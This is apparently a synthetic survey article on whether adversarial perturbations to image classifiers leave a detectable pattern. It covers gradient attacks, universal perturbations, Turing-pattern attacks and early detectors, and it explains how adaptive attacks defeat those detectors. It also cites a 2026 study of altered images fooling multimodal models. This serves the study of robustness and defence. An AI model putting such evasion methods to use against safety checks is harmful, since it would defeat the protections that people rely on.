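# The search for a detectable pattern in adversarial perturbations

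## What an adversarial perturbation is and what a usable pattern would have to do

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, someone alters the pixel values of a photograph by amounts a viewer would hardly notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example, and a photograph not altered to cause an error is called a clean input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and produced them for every image network they tried.

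The weakness persists more than a decade later. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) tested leading multimodal models of spring 2026, which take images as well as text, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. All of them misread subtly altered images. In hundreds of trials, the alterations had the intended effect between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. According to the paper, defences either fail quickly against attacks designed to beat them or cover only a narrow set of attacks.

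Researchers have long hoped to screen a model's inputs for adversarial perturbations without changing the model itself. If the perturbations shared a recognisable mark, a detector (a rule or a second model that flags suspicious inputs) could reject any input that carried it. Whether such a mark exists depends a good deal on what counts as one.

### Logits, gradients and budgets

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. Three datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains grey handwritten digits of 784 numbers each, CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, with 3,072 numbers each, and ImageNet contains larger photographs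 in 1,000 classes.

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. Most attacks use little more than this gradient to adjust the pixels and raise the loss.

Adding a perturbation δ to a clean image x gives x + δ. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) adopts the definition that x + δ is an adversarial example if the model labels x correctly but x + δ wrongly, x + δ is still a valid image, and the distance between the two is at most ε, the perturbation budget. An older convention sets no budget and asks for the smallest δ that changes the label.

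Measuring distance requires a norm, which expresses the size of a whole perturbation as one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The L0 norm counts how many pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe L-infinity as a maximum budget for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change.

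Whether a perturbation is small depends on the norm used to measure it. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L-infinity size of about 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 instead reduces the L2 size to 1 but makes the L-infinity size about 32 times larger. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three norms measures human perception perfectly.

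Adversarial perturbations differ sharply from random noise. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy (a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1) that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the same kind of network's accuracy to zero. The damage depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size, which is why a search for structure looked promising from the start.

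### The attacks that recur

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard iterative attack.

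*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to an image that flips the classifier's label. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label flips. Its perturbations were about five times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method, and at least ten times smaller on ImageNet.

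The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of δ plus a weighted term that stays high until the logit of a wrong class, chosen in advance, exceeds all the others. A setting in that term controls how large that logit's lead must be, so the attacker can choose between a narrow error and a confident one.

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model and uses no gradients.

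Different attack methods leave different patterns. The fast gradient sign method produces a perturbation with essentially two values, plus ε and minus ε, which is an unusually conspicuous pattern. DeepFool stops just past a decision boundary, where the model's scores for the top two classes are nearly equal. PGD keeps increasing the loss within the perturbation budget, and often ends with the model assigning high confidence to a wrong class. A detector that flags nearly equal scores could therefore catch DeepFool and miss PGD entirely.

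Some perturbations also work on models they were not made for, which is called transfer. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, adversarial examples made for one small network caused another with a different layout to misclassify 20% of the images, while larger random noise caused no errors. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. An attacker can therefore develop perturbations on a substitute model, and the perturbations cannot be accidents of one training run.

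The main alternative to detection is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit classifier's error on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues framed it as two nested optimisations. The inner one finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer one chooses the weights that keep this worst loss low. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they ran.

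That last figure is an estimate of robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Testing with attacks gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because nobody can try every perturbation. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but two, and lower by more than ten percentage points for 13. AutoAttack has since become the common test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard had used it to rank over 120 defence models.

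### Three places to look for a pattern

The word "pattern" covers three different things in this literature, and results about one of them often pass for results about another.

A pattern may lie in the perturbation itself, which is the difference between the adversarial image and the clean one. It may have a recurring texture, be concentrated in certain frequencies, or share a direction with the perturbations of many other images. The extreme case is a universal perturbation, a single change that causes errors on many inputs.

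The pattern may instead be a trace in the perturbed input, making x + δ as a whole statistically unlike a natural image. A common version of this idea supposes that natural images occupy the data manifold, a thin region of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and that adversarial examples fall outside it.

The trace may instead appear in the model's response, even if the pixels look ordinary. For example, the inner layers may show unusual activity, or the label may change when someone blurs the image slightly or adds randomness to the network.

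Evidence of structure in the perturbation δ is the easiest to gather but the least useful to a defender, who never sees δ alone. When δ is added to a detailed photograph, the photograph may obscure even a strong regularity.

### Four tests

To serve as a general sign of attack, a pattern would have to meet four conditions:

1. It appears across attacks, models and datasets.
2. It is rare in clean inputs.
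3. A defender can measure it without the original input.
4. An attacker cannot remove it at small cost.

A usable pattern must first hold broadly, because it is easy to mistake a quirk of one experiment for a property of attacks. One early signal separated attacked MNIST digits from clean ones very well. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) traced it to border pixels that are nearly always zero in that dataset, and they found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

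A usable pattern must be detectable without the original image, which rules out any method that subtracts the original. A researcher has both x and x + δ, but a deployed system receives only one image, which could be either. The system may try to reconstruct a clean version, by smoothing for example, and compare the two. But smoothing also removes real detail, so the difference mixes that detail with whatever perturbation was removed.

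Many detection results that look respectable don't hold up when attacks are rare. At a given threshold, a detector has a true-positive rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. Suppose a service receives a million images, 100 of them adversarial, and runs a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

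- Correct flags: 90% of 100, or 90.
- False flags: 5% of 999,900, or about 50,000.

Fewer than one flag in 500 is correct. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1%, the rate at which Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting detection results, still leaves about 10,000 false flags and the same 90 correct ones. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about nine in 100,000.

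Many papers instead report a single number, the AUC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks when few false alarms are allowed. If the scores of clean and adversarial inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUC of about 0.98. With its threshold set so that only nine clean images in 100,000 trigger it, it catches roughly a fifth of the attacks.

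How much this matters depends on the setting. When attacks make up half of all inputs, about 95% of the same detector's flags are correct. A false flag also does less harm if it only prompts a second check than if it blocks a user. Laboratory tests usually mix clean and adversarial images in similar numbers, so their precision figures don't apply to a service that receives mostly clean inputs.

### What the attacker knows

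The remaining condition, that the pattern must be hard to remove, depends on the attacker. A fixed attack takes no account of the detector, but an adaptive attack does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model, which states what an attacker may know and change.

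In the simplest case, the attacker adds a term for the detector's score to the quantity the attack already minimises. The same gradient search then looks for a small change that makes the label wrong and keeps the detector's score below its threshold. To measure how much the detector hinders the attacker, one can compare how large the perturbation must be, and how often the attack succeeds, with and without the detector. If the sizes are nearly equal, the pattern came from the way earlier attacks worked and was not needed to fool the model.

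Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data, and so must build a copy, attack that, and rely on the attack transferring to the original. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about both the classifier and the detector.

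These levels describe what an attacker knows about the detector, so they do not correspond exactly to the more familiar terms white-box, gray-box and black-box, which Vassilev uses for attacker knowledge in a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For example, a zero-knowledge attacker in Carlini and Wagner's scheme has full, white-box access to the classifier. NIST's (2025) taxonomy treats knowledge as one dimension of an attack, alongside the attacker's goals and capabilities.

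Success against a zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the defence, proves little. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and says there is no justification for studying such an attacker. It adds that Carlini and Wagner included that setting only to show that some detectors failed even there, and that they regretted not making this explicit. Failure is still informative, because a detector that misses attacks made without knowledge of it is very unlikely to stop better-informed ones.

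The strength of an adaptive test depends on the person who designs it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from leading conferences whose authors had attempted adaptive evaluations, and got past all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defence. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which limits AutoAttack too. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence, and a detector that survives it must still be tested by someone who has studied how that detector works.

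## Early explanations and directions shared across images, 2013–2022

Before researchers tried to detect adversarial perturbations, they argued about why such small changes work. Their explanations differ on whether the perturbations for different images should have anything in common, which matters for detection.

### Pockets, straight lines and tilted boundaries

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. They suggested as a possible explanation that the pockets are extremely rare but lie near almost every image, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers. A random real number is almost never rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

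Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a toy classifier. It sorts numbers into positive and negative, and is wrong only on the rational ones. It makes no errors on random numbers, yet each of them has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. If networks behaved like this, each perturbation would be a local accident and a detector would have no regularity to learn. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a rule.

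Szegedy and colleagues' own experiments fit poorly with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. They took perturbations made for one MNIST network and enlarged them from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, keeping the direction the same. The enlarged perturbations still fooled that network every time. They also raised the error of a second network, trained on the same images, from 26% to 98%, and that of a third, trained on different images, from 6% to 43%. Random noise of the same size caused errors of about 3%. Enlarging a perturbation should move the image out of a tiny pocket, so these results fit better with a broad region on the far side of a decision boundary.

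Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that such broad regions exist because networks behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each of the n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Every term in the sum then rises, and the output shifts by

ε × n × (mean absolute weight)

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. With ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, and a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the shift is about 5.9. In a two-class model, that turns 95% confidence in the right class into 95% confidence in the wrong one. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and with all weights of size 0.01 the typical shift would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller.

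This account is the most hopeful for building a detector, because a linear model has the same gradient at every image. One perturbation therefore works for all of them, with its sign reversed for the other class. Goodfellow and colleagues used such a perturbation, with ε = 0.25, to raise the error of a linear classifier of handwritten threes and sevens from 1.6% to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave much like linear models. As they moved an MNIST image further along one adversarial direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. Any direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient should therefore fool the network if the step is long enough. They also suggested that networks trained for one task all resemble the same linear classifier, which would explain why adversarial examples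 transfer between them. They tested examples made for a deep network on a plain linear classifier, and when both models erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 54.3% for a radial basis function network, a less linear model that responds only near learned centres.

Tanay and Griffin objected that the score of the clean image also grows with n, so the shift does not grow relative to the score. They enlarged the threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 50 times as many values, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified required a perturbation with an L2 size of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, an increase roughly in proportion to the side of the image. The perturbation looked equally strong to a viewer at both sizes, so high dimension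 alone had not made the attack easier.

They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so pushing an image across the boundary means turning its right half grey and then white, and a person would change the label too. They noted that even on MNIST, the perturbations that defeat linear classifiers are plainly visible and look like an average three minus an average seven. Those that defeat a deep ImageNet network look like fine noise, which the linear account does not predict, although it does predict shared perturbations.

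Their alternative starts from the data manifold, the region where the data lie. A boundary can separate the classes well on the manifold and still pass very close to the data just off it. For example, two classes might lie at −1 and +1 on one axis, x₁, and hardly vary along a second axis, x₂. A boundary at x₁ = 0 is a distance of 1 from every point. Tilting the boundary to x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 leaves accuracy unchanged, because x₂ is always near zero, but reduces the distance from each class to the boundary to about 0.1. The shortest path across the boundary then runs almost entirely along x₂, the direction in which the data hardly vary.

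For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin described the strength of adversarial examples with a single angle, between the classifier's boundary and that of a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest average. The angle can grow without loss of accuracy if the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data vary little. A strong penalty on large weights kept their classifiers close to the nearest-average rule, but with a weak penalty the boundary tilted to fit the training data, which produced strong adversarial examples.

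Boundary tilting implied that perturbed images should stray in directions in which clean images barely vary, which defenders could measure. Shamir (2021) developed the idea in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, which proposed that training first brings the boundary very close to the image manifold and then adds shallow bulges that put each training image on the correct side. This would explain why the perturbations are tiny and look like noise.

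But "off the manifold" describes a pattern only loosely, because a low-dimensional manifold in a high-dimensional space can be left in very many directions, as Hadfield-Menell (2018) stressed in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. An attack also need not leave the manifold. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) recounts experiments that used generative models to approximate the manifold, in which adversarial examples generally left it but some stayed on it. The pattern may also weaken as models improve. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold, and conjectures that such training removes the tilt.

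### One perturbation for many images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single small perturbation can make a deep network mislabel most ImageNet photographs. The algorithm starts with a perturbation of zero and goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that does, adds it, and shrinks the total if it exceeds a size limit. It repeats the passes until the perturbation fools the network on a large enough share of the images.

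They used 10,000 images to make one perturbation for each of six networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They then measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes, on 50,000 photographs that the algorithm had not used. It ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. A perturbation made for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled the network on more than 30% of the new photographs.

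The perturbations also transferred between networks. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each one on the other five, fooling rates ranged from 39.2% to 74.0%. The perturbation made for VGG-19 fooled every other network on more than half of the images. The networks assigned most of the perturbed photographs to a few dominant classes, which the algorithm had not chosen in advance.

To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined which way the decision boundary faces near different images. The smallest perturbation that takes an image to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary at that point, so it is called a normal. For the network CaffeNet, they computed a normal for each of many images, scaled each normal to length 1, and made them the columns of a matrix.

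The singular values of a matrix show how strongly its columns concentrate along a few common directions. A two-class linear classifier would give a single non-zero value, because its boundary has the same orientation everywhere. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, compared with a slow decline for random columns, so a fairly small set of directions accounts for much of the boundary's orientation near natural images.

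They then tested whether those directions could fool the network without any further search. They drew a random vector with an L2 norm of 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors, which have the largest singular values. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images not used in the calculation, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same norm from the whole input space and 85% for the universal perturbation. Most of the universal perturbation's success came from searching for the best direction, but restricting random noise to the shared subspace nearly quadrupled its success rate. This is solid evidence of structure in perturbations, although the test covered only one network.

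### Singular vectors and Turing patterns

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found a way to make universal perturbations that takes less computation and does not use class boundaries. For a small perturbation v, the change in a hidden layer's output is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the input. They looked for the v within the budget that makes this change largest over a small batch of images. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, which they found by repeatedly multiplying by J and its transpose, without having to store the very large matrix.

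With 64 images, their best perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the validation photographs, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet50 on 44%. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. The perturbation for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than those networks' own perturbations did.

Layers near the input gave the best results, and the perturbations had edge-like textures, similar to published images of what activates an edge-detecting layer in GoogLeNet. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that such a perturbation adds many false edges to the image. If most networks learn to detect edges in their early layers, this would also explain why the perturbations transfer between networks.

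The textures reminded other researchers of animal coats. In 1952 Alan Turing showed how two interacting chemicals that diffuse at different rates can turn a uniform surface into spots or stripes. A simple computer version uses a grid of cells, each set to +1 or −1. At every step, each cell's new value is the sign of a weighted sum of its neighbours, with positive weights for near ones and negative weights for those in a ring further out. Spots or stripes of a characteristic width emerge.

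Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata*, argued that the resemblance has a mathematical cause. In one version of Khrulkov and Oseledets' method, each step replaces the perturbation v by

v ← sign(JᵀJv)

The grid model replaces its pattern p by

p ← sign(Y ⋆ p)

where Y ⋆ p means applying the same small filter Y at every position. The two rules coincide if JᵀJ, averaged over many images, also acts as one fixed filter. Tursynbek and colleagues proved that it does for a simplified network, without pooling or skip connections, under assumptions about its units. In such a network each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and the proof requires these on-off states to have similar averages across positions, to be independent between layers, and to vary together in the same way everywhere in the image.

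The assumptions hold only roughly. In VGG-19, the averages varied by about 8% to 15% in most of the layers tested. The on-off states of neighbouring layers matched between 48% and 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no relation, and the match increased with depth. Still, the theory suggested that perturbations made for deeper layers should have coarser textures, and they did in the first 15 layers of VGG-19. Computing a perturbation from plain white images instead of photographs changed it very little, so the pattern reflects the network's filters much more than the pictures.

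They then used Turing patterns as attacks. All the figures below are for VGG-19 with the same limit of 10 per pixel value.

| Universal perturbation | What the attacker uses | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | the network's gradients on 10,000 images | 77.8% |
| Khrulkov and Oseledets | one layer's derivatives on 64 images | 60% |
| Tursynbek and colleagues, random pattern | nothing from the network | 52.6% |
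| Tursynbek and colleagues, tuned filter | the network's labels on 512 images | about 76–80% |

Random patterns also fooled MobileNetV2 on 52.8% of images and InceptionV3 on 45.3%, so part of the weakness is common to quite different convolutional networks. (Some of the tuned patterns amount to little more than a single wave, which connects them to work on Fourier sensitivity.)

Tuning made the patterns more specific, and the patterns that worked best on a given model were not the ones that worked a little on every model. One pattern that Tursynbek and colleagues tuned on MobileNetV2 fooled that network on 94.8% of images, but it fooled InceptionV3 on only 35%, less than a random pattern did.

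### How many directions an attacker has

While the shared subspace describes what many images have in common, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a model on the same image. In a locally linear model, a perturbation works if it points far enough along the gradient. If a unit vector must have a component of at least α in the gradient's direction, at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular vectors can qualify, because the squares of their components cannot add up to more than 1. With α = 0.2, 25 directions fit. Tramèr and colleagues constructed such sets and tested every member.

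On MNIST, with perturbations of L2 size up to 5, an average of 44 directions per image fooled a fully connected network. About 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%, so the directions bound a continuous region of errors. For two convolutional networks, the average was 15 directions, about two of which transferred.

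These counts show that blocking one direction leaves an attacker with others. Tramèr and colleagues built a separate set of directions around each image's own gradient, and nothing in the experiment requires the sets for two images to overlap. The counts therefore don't show that adversarial perturbations as a whole occupy a 25-dimensional space, although they are sometimes quoted that way.

Perturbations often transfer between networks for a related reason. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries along the same line from an image, and found that it was usually smaller than the distance from the image to either boundary. A slightly longer step therefore usually crosses both. Transfer is not inevitable, however, as they also constructed a variant of MNIST on which perturbations failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

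In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) worked out when an attacker confined to a given subspace can succeed. For two-class models with suitably smooth scores, success depends on the margin and the alignment. The margin is the model's score divided by the length of the score's gradient, which is roughly the distance to the decision boundary. The alignment is the fraction of the gradient's length that remains after projection onto the subspace. The attacker needs a perturbation whose length is roughly the margin divided by the alignment.

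This explains why shared directions work, because the main singular vectors of the gradients are, by construction, well aligned with many gradients at once. It also shows that an attacker doesn't need these directions. A random subspace of k dimensions out of d has an alignment of about √(k/d), which is about 1/20 for 388 dimensions and a photograph with 150,528 values. An attacker confined to that subspace could still succeed with a perturbation about 20 times as large as normal.

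Dohmatob and colleagues confirmed their bounds on small networks, the largest of which was a standard network for telling handwritten zeros from eights. They also cite an earlier attack on full-sized ImageNet photographs that succeeded over 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 values, chosen at random. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies attacks restricted to fixed subspaces on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. It reports that one can estimate the success of these attacks from the success of an unrestricted attack and the ratio between the dimensions of the subspace and the full image space.

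### Why shared directions did not give a detector

A detector might be able to check for a low-dimensional subspace that captures many perturbations, and the researchers who built the first detectors were encouraged by the universal perturbations. However, the same experiments also gave reasons for caution.

Universal perturbations for the same network can point in nearly perpendicular directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues produced five for GoogLeNet by shuffling the order of the images. The five had a similar texture, but the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A detector that compares inputs with one of them would therefore register at most a tenth of another's strength.

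Training against known perturbations helped only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images with perturbations from a pool of ten, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. Its fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the procedure with a fresh pool, the rate rose to 80.0%.

The directions also depend on the model. Defenders could compute the subspace for their own network, but they would have to recompute it after every retraining. An attacker may also use a perturbation computed on a different network, and the transfer results show that these often work even though they differ from the ones computed on the defender's network.

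An attack on a single image is harder still to detect, because it can be much smaller. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' figures imply that the smallest adversarial perturbation for a typical photograph had an L2 size of about 50, against 2,000 for their universal perturbation and about 50,000 for the photograph itself. If a photograph's size were spread evenly over all directions, the part within a 100-dimensional subspace would have a size of about 1,300, with a typical variation of about 90 from one photograph to the next. A universal perturbation that lay wholly in the subspace would raise the 1,300 to about 2,400, which a detector could easily notice. A perturbation of size 50 would change it by at most 50, which is less than the ordinary variation. Real photographs are spread far less evenly, so the part within the subspace probably varies even more.

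An attacker who knew about the check could avoid the subspace entirely. In a locally linear model, this multiplies the size of the necessary perturbation by 1/√(1 − s), where s is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace. If s is one half, the factor is 1.4. If s is nine tenths, the factor is about 3.2, and a perturbation of size 50 would grow to about 160, still less than a tenth of the size of the universal one. A subspace check might catch careless universal attacks, but it would not meet the requirement that an attacker be unable to remove the pattern while keeping the perturbation small.

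### Noise that changes nothing

*Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2025 conference paper by Chen, Li and colleagues, showed why a defender cannot identify an attack by looking for added noise alone, without regard to its direction. If a layer receives two pixel values and outputs only their sum, raising one value and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, however large the amount. In general, a linear layer with n inputs and m independent outputs, where n is greater than m, has an (n − m)-dimensional space of input changes that do not affect its output. If this is the network's first layer, those changes do not affect any later layer either.

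Chen and colleagues call these changes harmless perturbations, and they can span many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a first layer of 1,000 fully connected units leaves 2,072 harmless dimensions. When they added harmless perturbations of increasing size to images for a ResNet-50 network, even the largest changed the outputs by less than 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Random noise over the same range of sizes changed the outputs by 0.12 to 5.0, and adversarial perturbations changed them by 5.5 to 11.3.

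Any perturbation splits into a harmless part, which leaves the model's output unchanged, and a perpendicular part, which causes all of the change. The amount of noise is therefore a misleading measure of a perturbation's effect. A visibly corrupted image may get the same answer as the original, so a detector that flagged it would raise a false alarm. An attacker can also add harmless noise to an adversarial perturbation, changing its size and texture but not its effect, as long as the total stays within the allowed size.

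No perturbation is perfectly harmless to a first layer that has at least as many independent outputs as inputs, although Chen and colleagues still found directions with very little effect. Harmless perturbations are also specific to a model, as universal ones largely are. Noise that was harmless to one network markedly changed the outputs of another, and Chen and colleagues proposed using such noise as a fingerprint to identify models.

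## The first detectors and their retest, 2016–2017

Between August 2016 and April 2017, seven papers proposed ten ways to recognise adversarial examples or undo their effect. Each method relied on a supposed regularity in the pixels or in the network's response to them, and each worked well against at least some of the attacks its inventors tried. Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner retested all ten on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They had to reimplement seven of them because no code was available, even on request.

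Many of the original results came from quick attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, which is slower but finds smaller perturbations. They ran it first as a fixed attack and then in adaptive versions designed to make the network mislabel an input and the detector classify it as normal. Against unprotected networks, the perturbations had an average L2 size of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10.

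### Networks that learn to recognise attacks

The most direct way to look for a pattern is to train a network to recognize adversarial examples. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) added an eleventh class for adversarial examples to a digit classifier and trained it on clean and attacked digits together. They used both the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by large amounts, choosing at each step the pixel that contributes most to the wrong label. The retrained network assigned more than 99.7% of the fast-gradient-sign examples and 84% of the JSMA examples to the extra class, and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of clean digits.

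How well the network caught a new attack depended on which attack it was trained on. When Grosse and colleagues trained it only on JSMA examples, it also caught 96.6% of fast-gradient-sign examples of moderate strength. When they trained it only on fast-gradient-sign examples, it caught 9.6% of JSMA examples and misclassified the rest. The method also worked poorly on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by yes-or-no features. Retraining didn't stop JSMA there, although the attack had to change an average of 5.8 features instead of 2.3.

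Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to sort images into clean and adversarial. It was over 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. But the detector was very sensitive to perturbation size. After training on CIFAR-10 images with changes of 0.03 per pixel value, it caught 99.97% of attacks of that size and only 0.3% of attacks with changes of 0.01.

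The detector also failed when it was trained on fast gradient sign method examples and tested on JSMA examples, or the reverse. When trained on both attacks together, it was over 99% accurate on each. Gong and colleagues found no single pattern common to both attacks. They compared the difference between the two kinds of adversarial example to that between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, since a network can learn both datasets, but learning one doesn't prepare it for the other.

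They also tried to disguise adversarial images from the detector by perturbing them a second time. The detector still flagged practically all of them, and they concluded that adversarial images were difficult to disguise this way.

Carlini and Wagner found the detectors of Grosse and colleagues and of Gong and colleagues easy to evade. They trained both on MNIST examples from their stronger attack, and the detectors caught about 98% of new examples made in the same way. On CIFAR-10, however, catching 70% of attacks meant wrongly flagging 40% of clean images. When the attacker knew the detector, the attack succeeded every time. The average size of the perturbation on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 2.26 (10%) against Grosse and colleagues' detector and to 2.31 (13%) against Gong and colleagues'. On CIFAR-10 the increase was under 5%.

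An attacker could also defeat the detector without knowing its parameters. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained a protected network on each half, and attacked one using only the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% larger than in the same experiment on unprotected networks. In a later version of their paper, Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, but pointed out that these attacks take more computation.

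### A detector attached to the classifier

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the pattern inside the classifier. Their main classifier was a 32-layer residual network that labelled 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They attached a small convolutional network, the detector, to one of its inner layers. The detector takes that layer's output and computes the probability that the image is adversarial.

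They trained the classifier first and froze its weights, so adding the detector did not change the classifier's answers. They then made an adversarial version of every training image and trained the detector to tell clean images from altered ones. The test sets were also half clean and half adversarial, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Metzen and colleagues tested five attacks: the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, a similar iterative attack limited by the L2 norm, and two versions of DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 the detector was more than 80% accurate on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate on those that cut it below 10%. People could not see the difference between the clean and altered images.

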